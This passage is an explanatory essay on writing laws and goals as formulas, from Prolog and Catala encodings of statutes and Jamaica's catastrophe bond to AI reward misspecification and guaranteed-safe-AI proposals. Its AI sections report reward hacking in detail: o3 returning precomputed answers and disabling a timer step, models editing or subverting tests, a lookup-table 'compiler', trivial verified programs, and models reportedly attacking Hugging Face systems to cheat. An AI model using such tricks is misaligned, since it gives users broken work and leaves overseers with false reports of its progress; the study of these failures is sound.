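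Allen's method left words such as "benevolent" unchanged. He also let drafters use the ordinary "or" when they wanted to be ambiguous, as legislators sometimes do. *Logic and Laws* similarly argues that vague words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are useful because they let a tribunal soften an otherwise harsh rule.

### A nationality act in Prolog

Allen's diagrams still needed a person to apply them. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated much of the British Nationality Act into logic that a computer could apply to individual cases (*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, 1986). They used Prolog, a programming language whose rules have the form "A if B and C". To establish A, Prolog tries to establish B and C, and a companion program prompts the user for any missing facts. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in the summer of 1983, without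 help from a lawyer. The complete version had about 500 rules.

Section 1(1) of the Act makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if either parent is a citizen or "settled" there. The researchers' first version was roughly:

x is a British citizen if

- x was born in the UK on date y, and
- y is on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act came into force, and
- z is a parent of x, and
- on date y, z was a British citizen or settled in the UK.

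The rules first used the condition "z is a parent of x", but later sections of the Act made parenthood depend on the date. A man was the "father" only of his legitimate children, and a child could become legitimate when the parents married. The condition therefore had to become "z is a parent of x on a certain date" in every rule that used it.

Section 1(2) was harder. It covers a newborn baby found abandoned in the UK. The law treats the baby as born there to a parent who qualified under section 1(1), "unless the contrary is shown". If Q stands for "the baby was born to a qualifying parent", the contrary is "not Q", and the condition for citizenship becomes "not (not Q)". The result depends on what each "not" means.

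In ordinary logic the two "nots" cancel out, leaving Q. Somebody would then have to prove that a parent qualified, which is usually impossible when nobody knows who the parents are. Prolog has a different "not", called negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program can't prove it. If both "nots" work this way, the program finds no qualifying parent, concludes "not Q" and denies the baby citizenship. Sergot and colleagues point out that this is "exactly the opposite" of the Act's intended result. They decided that the first "not" should mean "nobody can prove" and the second should be ordinary negation. The baby is then a citizen unless someone can prove that neither parent qualified.

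Prolog couldn't handle ordinary "not" directly, so the program prompted its user to say whether each parent had failed to qualify. It did this only after someone had identified both parents, and if either was unknown, the baby was a citizen.

Parliament's intention here isn't difficult to see, and Sergot and colleagues found less ambiguity in the Act than they had expected. But they recognised that intention by thinking about abandoned babies, because the notation could express several readings exactly and provided no basis for choosing the right one.

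Writing the Act as a program also revealed a case that its drafters seem not to have foreseen. If an abandoned child's parents were later found and neither had qualified, the program would now conclude that the child is not a citizen. The Act had no provision for withdrawing citizenship that the authorities had already recognised, and the program's answer doesn't settle whether they should withdraw it.

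Terms such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" remained undefined. The simplest treatment was to assume that such a term applied and make the answer conditional, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Where the Act let a minister relax a time limit if he thought fit, the researchers added a second rule that applied if the minister had decided to do so. In both cases, the program usefully shows exactly where someone has to make a judgement but doesn't help them make it.

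Sergot and colleagues compared their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. A theorem needs a rigorous proof from the axioms, but there is "no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". The researchers had to revise their rules by trial and error.

### Catala and the French family benefits

The amount of a tax bill or a child benefit depends mostly on numbers and dates, whereas citizenship sometimes depends on character. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (*Catala*, 2021) describe the laws that set these amounts as "algorithms in disguise", and they designed the programming language Catala for such laws.

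Their main example is section 121 of the American tax code. Under its first paragraph, people who sell their home pay no tax on the gain if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The next paragraph limits the untaxed gain to $250,000. A later one raises that limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and another cancels the whole exemption for anyone who has used it in the past two years. Anyone who reads only the first paragraph could get the wrong answer.

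Statutes usually begin with the general rule, but programmers often have to write the special cases first. This reordering makes the code hard to compare with the law. Catala lets a programmer follow the statute's order, writing the general rule first and adding the exceptions later. *CUTECat* (2024), which describes a testing tool for Catala, says that the legal text and the code appear together in one document. If two exceptions apply at once and nobody has ranked them, the program reports a conflict and shows where the exceptions are.

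A machine-checked proof covers part of the compiler that translates Catala into ordinary code, but people have to check the translation from the statute into Catala. In French government agencies, lawyers usually write a detailed description of the law for programmers, who may never look at the statute. Staff at one agency told Merigoux and colleagues that these descriptions were often unclear, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work through the text together. Writing about 15% of section 121 this way took four two-hour sessions.

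Even these laws require some interpretation. Catala stores a length of time as a number of days, so someone has to decide how many days are in "two years". Election rules are also largely arithmetic, but *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites work by Coppola in which competing readings of the Italian electoral law produced different sets of deputies when applied to the 2022 votes. One of the readings reproduced the official result.

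Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers could read the code. They gave 18 French law students part of the program for section 121, in which they had deliberately replaced a ≤ with a ≥. After a short explanation and a chance to ask questions, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of the seven noticed the error. The researchers found this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students didn't know American tax law. Still, the other five were apparently willing to certify incorrect code, much as the players in Siu's capture-the-flag experiment accepted specifications that allowed them to lose.

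Comparing two programs can be a better way to find errors than reading one. The team wrote the whole French family benefits calculation in Catala, from 27 articles of the social security code and various government orders, and reported that this uncovered "a bug in the official implementation". The bug seems to have been in OpenFisca, an open-source model of French taxes and benefits. *Grading Executable Legal Rules* reports that Catala's results matched those of the official benefits simulator and exposed a rule that OpenFisca had omitted.

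The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) lists experiments with machine-readable rules in seven countries, including France, Germany and Japan. It argues that governments risk losing control of how software applies their laws as AI takes on government work. Australia has already had a costly failure, though with an ordinary government computer system. Its "robodebt" scheme used automated data matching to decide who had received too much welfare. The software contained legal errors, and the government demanded that people repay hundreds of thousands of debts they did not owe. It later settled a class action for more than A$1.8 billion.

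### Three people and one Copyright Act

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested whether trained people working separately produce similar code from the same law, as they should if encoding is only translation. Their three legally trained research assistants had already worked together on coding Australian laws. In the first week, each spent up to seven and a half hours encoding four exceptions to copyright, such as fair dealing for research or study, and could not talk to the others. In the second week, they encoded three other sections of the same Act after spending two hours agreeing on the basic terms.

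The researchers measured how similar each pair of versions was by dividing the number of shared items by the average number of items in the two versions. They did this for the terms and for the rules built from them, then again after standardizing spelling, tense and layout. The table gives the averages for the three pairs.

| | Terms, week 1 | Terms, week 2 | Rules, week 1 | Rules, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
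| As submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% | 0% | 1.01% |
| After tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The zero is less alarming than it looks, because the measure compares strings of characters, not meanings. It counts "if A or B, then C" as different from the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", even though they are equivalent. Some people also divided the law into much smaller pieces than others did. The improvement in the second week is hard to interpret as well, since the sections were different and there were only three participants.

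Some of the differences did concern the law. The Act lists matters "to which regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use of a work is fair. Two participants encoded these as obligations, but the third did not. One participant treated "research or study" as a single term, although an Australian court had considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study. Both choices are valid code, so neither would have caused an error message.

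Agreeing on terms made the versions more alike but may not have made them more accurate, because three people who agree on a mistaken term will all use it. Only a court can settle what an Australian statute means, and Australian courts don't give advice before there is a real dispute. Until a court rules, Witt and colleagues regard a coded version as just one interpretation. They had the participants mark terms that would need human judgement, such as "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work, with an asterisk. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) write in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that researchers increasingly doubt the older view of coding a law as literal translation.

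### Language models as translators

Language models have made writing the code much faster. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn the data-breach laws of 13 American states into Python. Nearly all the code compiled, and the model identified most kinds of legal detail accurately. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a test by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of its code was syntactically valid. Current models would probably do better. But valid code can still misstate the law, as the law students' program with the wrong ≥ did.

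Someone has to write the answer key used to test whether the code is right. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules*, the answers in the Catala test came from the researchers, while some tests of tax calculations use commercial tax software. A model that scores well agrees with the researchers' or the software company's reading of the law. If that reading is wrong, a model that gets the law right will lose marks.

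Researchers can check formalised law without an answer key by looking for disagreements between different versions. *Grading Executable Legal Rules* describes work by Vernie and Grabmair, who had language models formalise provisions of EU law. They used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to find cases where the versions gave different results. Experts then reviewed those cases. Like TiCoder, this method misses any mistake that all the versions share.

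The kinds of mistakes are also changing. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites a study of AI-written versions of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in which most failures came from how the models abstracted the law and few from faulty logic. For example, a model might merge two legal concepts that should stay separate, as the participant did with "research or study". Allen's symbols, which were meant for errors of logic, wouldn't catch this kind of mistake.

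*Machina Pauliana* (2026) examines a Dutch rule that lets a bankrupt person's creditors have certain earlier transactions undone. People wrote the rule's structure in Catala, and a language model supplies the inputs, drawing on court decisions. The Catala program then combines those inputs in the same way every time. This makes it easier to see which answers came from the model's judgement, but it does not remove the need for that judgement. If the rule were "no vehicles in the park", the model would still have to decide whether roller skates were vehicles.

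### Jamaica's catastrophe bond

Drafters can avoid most of this by making a rule depend on something measurable. In 2024 the World Bank issued a catastrophe bond to insure Jamaica against hurricanes. Investors put up $150 million, which would go to Jamaica if a severe enough storm struck. The payout depended on the storm's path and its central pressure, which is lower in stronger hurricanes, rather than on the damage it caused.

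Hurricane Beryl hit Jamaica in July 2024. ImpactAlpha's *Jamaica’s catastrophe bond pays out in wake of Hurricane Melissa* reports that the Category 4 storm caused widespread damage but didn't meet the pressure thresholds in Jamaica's catastrophe bond, so the bond paid nothing. According to Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Absorb ‘Black Swan’ Event Dealt by Melissa* (2025), this led to calls to fundamentally rethink whether such bonds suit developing countries.

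Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm. The World Bank (2025) announced that the country would receive the full $150 million from its catastrophe bond after an outside firm, AIR Worldwide, checked the storm's pressure and path against the bond's terms. The firm confirmed the result nine days after landfall. Nobody had to inspect damage or argue about what counted as a disaster, whereas Polymarket's bettors had argued for weeks over whether Zelensky was wearing a suit.

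People did not dispute what the terms meant after either storm, but after Beryl they disputed whether the terms were good. Pressure is only a rough guide to the harm a hurricane does, which also depends on rain, flooding and where people live. A threshold makes the mismatch sharper. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes the replacement bond, which divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. The bond pays 30% of the $200 million cover, or $60 million, for a storm that just reaches the threshold in a box, but nothing for one that just misses every threshold, even though that storm may do as much damage.

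Whether the bond failed after Beryl depends on what it was for. If its purpose was to help Jamaica after any destructive hurricane, it failed. But the World Bank explains that Jamaica covers more common disasters in other ways, including credit arranged in advance and insurance from a regional fund, and uses the bonds only for the rarest and most severe ones. On that view, Jamaica got the cover it had paid for when Beryl hit in 2024, even if many people whose homes were damaged had expected something else. The government renewed the arrangement in May 2026, with $50 million more cover and a trigger that still depends on air pressure. The bank estimates that the new bond has about a 4% chance of paying anything in a given year.

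## What happens when an AI system optimises a goal written as a formula?

Jamaica's catastrophe bond used air pressure as a stand-in for damage. The two sometimes diverged, but nobody could control a hurricane to exploit the difference. Training an AI system, by contrast, searches for whatever behaviour scores highest on the written goal. If the search can find behaviour that scores highly without producing the intended result, the system may well learn that behaviour.

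### Two ways to write the goal

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. The designer writes the goal as a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, and training pushes the system to maximise that score. The standard kind is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and the system's next action, not on earlier events.

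Some tasks fit no Markov reward, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In a small version of one of their examples, a robot passes through two rooms and has to switch on the lamp in exactly one of them. Either room will do. Suppose the robot earns p₁ for pressing the switch in room 1 and s₁ for skipping it, and p₂ and s₂ for the same actions in room 2. Its four possible plans earn:

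- Room 1 only: p₁ + s₂
- Room 2 only: s₁ + p₂
- Both rooms: p₁ + p₂
- Neither room: s₁ + s₂

The two acceptable plans together earn p₁ + p₂ + s₁ + s₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of numbers can make each acceptable plan earn more than each unacceptable one. That would require the reward in room 2 to depend on what the robot did in room 1, which a Markov reward doesn't allow.

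Abel and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that checks whether a task has a suitable Markov reward in a given finite environment and, if so, constructs one. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer has to know where the system will operate. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies further tasks that no Markov reward can express, including some that involve balancing several objectives or avoiding risk.

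Temporal logic avoids the problem with the lamps. The designer can write "eventually one of the lamps is on, and never both". Software then compiles the formula into a small machine that records which parts have come true so far. The robot can read this record, and it earns a reward when the record shows that it has satisfied the formula. In room 2, the right action now depends on whether the record shows that the first lamp is on.

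A basic temporal logic formula is either true or false of the robot's behaviour as a whole, so it can't express that spilling a little coffee is better than spilling a lot. Signal temporal logic can, because it includes measurements. Somebody also has to build a detector for each condition in the formula, such as "the lamp is on". And because the formula is compiled into a reward, training ignores whatever the formula leaves out. A robot can satisfy "eventually the cup is on the table, and the robot never touches a wall" even if it spills everything in the cup on the way.

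### Why a small omission can be expensive

Suppose a designer values two things, in amounts a and b, and the true value of an outcome is √a + √b. More of either is better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Resources limit a + b to 10. The designer's formula counts only a, perhaps because b is hard to measure.

| | a | b | Formula's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 |
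| No spare resources left | 7 | 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| Further optimisation | 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| Full optimisation | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Best outcome for the designer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

At the start, 4 units of resources are idle. Using them to increase a raises the true value to 4.38, close to the best possible, so a designer who checked at this point would conclude that the formula worked well. From then on, the system can raise a only by taking from b. Raising a from 9 to 10 adds 0.16 to the true value but takes 1 from b. The score rises at every step, but the true value ends up lower than at the start.

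Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. In their model, the state of the world has a number of attributes that a person cares about, and they assume that:

- The person's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- Every attribute uses up limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value.
- The system's formula is continuous and increases with every attribute it counts, but it leaves out at least one.
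- The system keeps changing the world until its score approaches the maximum, or keeps growing if there is no maximum.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the formula omits will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one the formula includes. This is why b ends at 0 in the example.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about how bad the outcome can get. It adds the condition that, for every level of utility u, the states that resources allow and that are worth at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. They proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the optimisation of any incomplete formula to eventually push the person's utility down to any level one names, however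 low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the worked example, b can't go below 0, so the loss stops at 3.16. If b were a bank balance with no limit on debt, the loss would have no limit either.

One example of the theorem is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. In the model, optimising a formula that includes only two of these, whichever two, eventually leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

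The assumptions are strong: the person always wants more of everything, everything competes for the same resources, and the system never stops. They don't hold for someone who wants a list of numbers sorted, because a sorting program has nothing else of value to trade away.

A simplified formula is safe if raising its score never lowers the true value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows that finding one is rarely possible if the system can choose among all behaviours, including random mixtures of actions. In that case, the formula is safe only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true value does, or if either the score or the true value is the same for every behaviour. Safe simplifications can exist when the system has only a finite list of behaviours to choose from.

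Besides leaving something out, a designer may reward a useful step towards the goal as if it were valuable in itself. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), rewarding the step a twentieth as much as the goal is enough to keep the system at the step permanently. It can collect the small reward repeatedly, whereas going on to the goal commits it to a long stretch without reward.

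### From a boat race to coding agents

The best-known real example is from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and not for making progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, and it never had to finish the course, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the points for targets had changed which behaviour was optimal. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, but the agent had no general knowledge from which to infer the purpose of a race.

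Today's language models can explain what a race is for, but they still engage in specification gaming, also called reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives examples from the organisation's tests of OpenAI's o3. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already computed the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program found and returned that answer and disabled a step the timer relied on, so it appeared to run almost instantly. METR detected gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on another, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function there.

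Gaming can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the formal tests in coding tasks so that they contradict the correct English instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. A model could therefore pass only by cheating. The instructions also told the models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. On tasks drawn from real software projects, GPT-5 still cheated 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong result, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests, while others redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

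In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 larger projects, from a file parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as each command of a database, but not a second set of tests that combined the features. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on projects of under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those of over 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the expected output for each visible test.

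Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too harsh. The lookup table was clearly a trick, but an agent that fails to make its features work together may just have found the project difficult. The result is much the same for the user, because the visible tests made the software look finished when it wasn't.

A better optimiser also finds more loopholes in the same tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), researchers had AI models look for incorrect patches that would pass the tests for 49 standard coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. A patch counted as incorrect if it behaved differently from the reference solution, so a few may have been acceptable alternatives. Because the models were asked to find loopholes, the figures measure how weak the tests are,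 not how often a model would exploit them unprompted. But they suggest that tests may be inadequate even if an older model didn't get round them.

Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried it in about 80% of its attempts at early versions of some difficult tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such figures, because studies differ in how they define an exploit and in whether the model can inspect the tests.

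It is also unclear whether more capable models do this more. Stronger models had smaller gaps in Zhao's study. In Zhong's, more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR measures ability by estimating the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

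### Verified code that does nothing useful

Rewarding a model for code that a verifier has proved correct is an obvious improvement on rewarding it for code that passes tests. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a small open-source model this way. The model wrote programs in Dafny and earned a full reward of 1 if the verifier accepted them, with partial credit for code that compiled. Its average reward on validation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

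Tan then examined the model's answers to five problems. One specification required only that the result be at least 0, so the model's program returned 0. Another included a function that calculated the answer, and the program just called it. Returning 0 would be useless to anyone, but calling the function gives a user the right answer and defeats only the researcher's aim of teaching the model to program.

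Five problems are too few to show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. Tan then took a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and removed those with unfaithful, trivial or revealing specifications, which left 1,149. When he trained the model on these, its average reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The remaining tasks were also harder, which may explain part of the difference.

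A model can also weaken the specification in the code it submits, or add an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a check that compares the submitted specification with the original and catches any change. The check can't help if the original was too weak.

Weak specifications are very common in research collections of verified programs. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,910 verified Dafny programs and showed that 3,323 of them (85%) had specifications that allow more than one output for the same input. One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification, which was labelled strong in its collection, requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder whose single rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the program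 correctly returns 462. The paper's tool replaced the whole program with one that returns 0, and the verifier accepted that too.

A formula that allows several outputs isn't always faulty, since a user may not care how a program orders two customers called Andersson. But if the reward depends only on the verifier, training doesn't favour the useful output over the useless one. An easy proof gets the same reward as a hard one, as it did when an AI prover solved the easier version of Erdős problem 124.

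AI agents can also prove the wrong thing without taking a shortcut. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote verified security software, including an encryption method called FrodoKEM. One routine always packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. The agents seem to have misread the standard. Every proof succeeded, and the error became apparent only when the larger versions failed tests with known answers.

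### What a human contractor knows

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare an incomplete formula to what economists call an incomplete contract, one that doesn't say what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, and most work anyway because the people carrying them out fill the gaps. A builder who agrees to fit a kitchen by Friday for a fixed price knows not to block the back door with a cupboard, because he has lived in houses and learned the customs of his trade. He also has reasons to act on this knowledge, since he wants the owner to recommend him and a court might side with the owner in a dispute.

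Unlike the boat-racing agent, o3 apparently had such knowledge. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it consistently said that its actions were what the user wanted. METR also tried adding instructions to a task that o3 usually gamed, running each version 20 times. In the results, which Rogero reproduces, the model planned to game the task in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended, and 70% when told that the work would help researchers to fight Alzheimer's disease. With so few runs, these differences mean little, but the added instructions clearly didn't stop the model from planning to game the task.

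METR suggests that a model may treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are fair. The Alzheimer's version makes this less likely, although METR acknowledges that the model could probably detect that the story was contrived. People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for better scores, and METR knows of only one who gamed a task as the models did. A few cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.

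Like models, human contractors don't always respect the purpose of an agreement. When enough money is at stake, people do exploit the wording, as whoever drained The DAO did. Interpreting a goal charitably requires both understanding what its author meant and tending to act on that understanding. Language models have acquired much of the understanding, but training on a formula rewards them for raising the score.

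### Making a formula safer to optimise

For some narrow tasks, a designer can close the gaps in a specification. Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and 587 of the programs they examined had one. One such program adds each number in a list to the next. If a specification is strong and also correct, a program verified against it cannot return a wrong answer, however much the AI system optimises. Strength alone doesn't guarantee this, because a specification that required 0 for every input would also be strong. Strength also concerns only the output, not running time or memory use.

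Giving a system a narrow task doesn't limit how it does the task. Passing a test is a narrow goal, but an agent with network access has many ways to achieve it. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. A designer who relies on a complete specification therefore also has to restrict what the system can do.

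The designer can also limit the optimisation. In the worked example, a system that had to leave b alone would stop at a = 7, with a true value of 4.38. If the designer then changed the formula to count b instead, the system would start moving resources back, and the designer could stop it at the best outcome, a = b = 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that both methods can work in their model, but acknowledge that each has a practical difficulty. Holding everything outside the formula constant is hard when nobody has a list of what that includes. Updating the formula works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and if they can switch it off or give it a new formula. In inverse reward design, the system instead treats the formula as evidence of what the designer wanted.

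Current models often infer what a person meant and do it. In *VeriContest* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of programming problems described in English, but correct formal specifications for only 57.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95.4% and 27.2%. For tasks like these, making a model write a formula and then optimise it could lose information that the English description conveyed.

Plain instructions can also greatly reduce cheating. On one set of impossible puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and explain any faulty test. With the same change, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the harder tasks from real software projects, giving GPT-5 a way to end the task and ask for human help reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. According to *Reward Hacking*,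 an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, this later model still cheated on 20% of impossible coding problems when told not to, compared with 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

In these experiments, English instructions made up for faults in the formal tests. Further training on formal scores may reduce this benefit. DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, while R1-Zero, a version of it with additional reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9%. One pair of models is weak evidence, but the increase is what one would expect if successful exploits earn rewards during training. Penalising the exploits that a monitor catches may also teach a model to use ones that the monitor misses. METR therefore suggests using the monitor to find faults in the scoring function and repairing them instead of penalising the model.

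## Where do proposals for directing AI put the interpretation?

METR's suggested repairs to scoring functions rely on people to interpret the goal after something has gone wrong. Several other proposals for directing AI systems differ in who interprets the goal and whether anyone can correct a mistake.

### Proofs about the outside world

The most formal proposal is guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a system with three parts:

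- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a proven limit on the probability that it won't.

Jeannette Wing, who defined specifications as Syn, Sem and Sat in 1990, is one of the 17 authors. In Jackson's terms, the world model is E, the assertions about how the machine's surroundings behave. Writing E as mathematics lets other people inspect it, and the proof can then cover what happens in the world as well as what the machine outputs.

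The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps, the system should stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum is about 99% for ten steps but only about 37% for a thousand.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. This rules out telling the system to maximize anything, because a system with that goal never has a reason to stop. In the worked example of an incomplete formula, stopping early would have saved the value that the formula left out.

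People do nearly all the interpreting here, before the system runs. If they get the world model wrong, a monitor may detect that events don't match the model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup system. The monitor won't detect a harm that the specification omits, because events may still match the model's predictions.

The approach therefore depends on whether people can write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. They could also train a neural network to recognise harm and use it in the specification, but the proof would then depend on how the network classifies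 harm.

Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A verification tool used on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars could show that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributed only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing to software. He thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ruling out misinformation by proof is harder still, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

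A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that the proposal was much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating bodies. Checking a sequence against a list of forbidden ones is easy, as checking air pressure was for Jamaica's catastrophe bond. But the list doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has added to it.

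Nora Ammann, another of the 17, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model has to be accurate but not exact. A prediction that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true and useful without giving the exact temperature. Similarly, a specification can list the states a system must avoid in one setting without describing everything people want. Sometimes the verifier only needs to prove that a backup controller could still bring the system to safety.

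Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He adds in a comment on Ammann's post that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that their approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important.

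Dalrymple and colleagues' examples support both sides. If an AI system translates a program from C to Rust, the old program supplies most of the specification, because the new one has to behave the same way. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which somebody would still have to define.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme to develop these ideas, which Dalrymple first directed and Ammann now directs. The original plan, from early 2024, was to put powerful AI behind a "gatekeeper" that would let through only verified outputs. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind such a gatekeeper.

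The plan has changed considerably. In late 2025 ARIA stopped a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary capabilities soon. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications. Its public programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, now lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices.

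ARIA's programme has moved towards a field where specifications are easier to write. For example, people don't need a theory of what counts as harm to write a rule that a program must not read memory outside its own area. ARIA did not give the difficulty of writing specifications as a reason for the change.

Ammann expects the remaining difficulty to become more visible. She writes that as AI agents produce more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also covers tools that help people express and audit specifications, and research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

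### A formula that points to a person

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification might define harm by how a group of wise people would hypothetically judge an outcome. A similar idea is the basis of QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), a proposal by Tamsin Leake of the research organisation Orthogonal.

A person receives a computer file containing a question, thinks about it for a fixed period, such as a day, and saves an answer in a second file. This has to happen only once, and any question will do. A formula then defines what the second file would have contained if the first had contained something else. If the new question is what an AI system should do, the system's goal is to follow the answer the person would have given. The imagined person can also pass notes to further imagined intervals, so the thinking can last much longer than a day.

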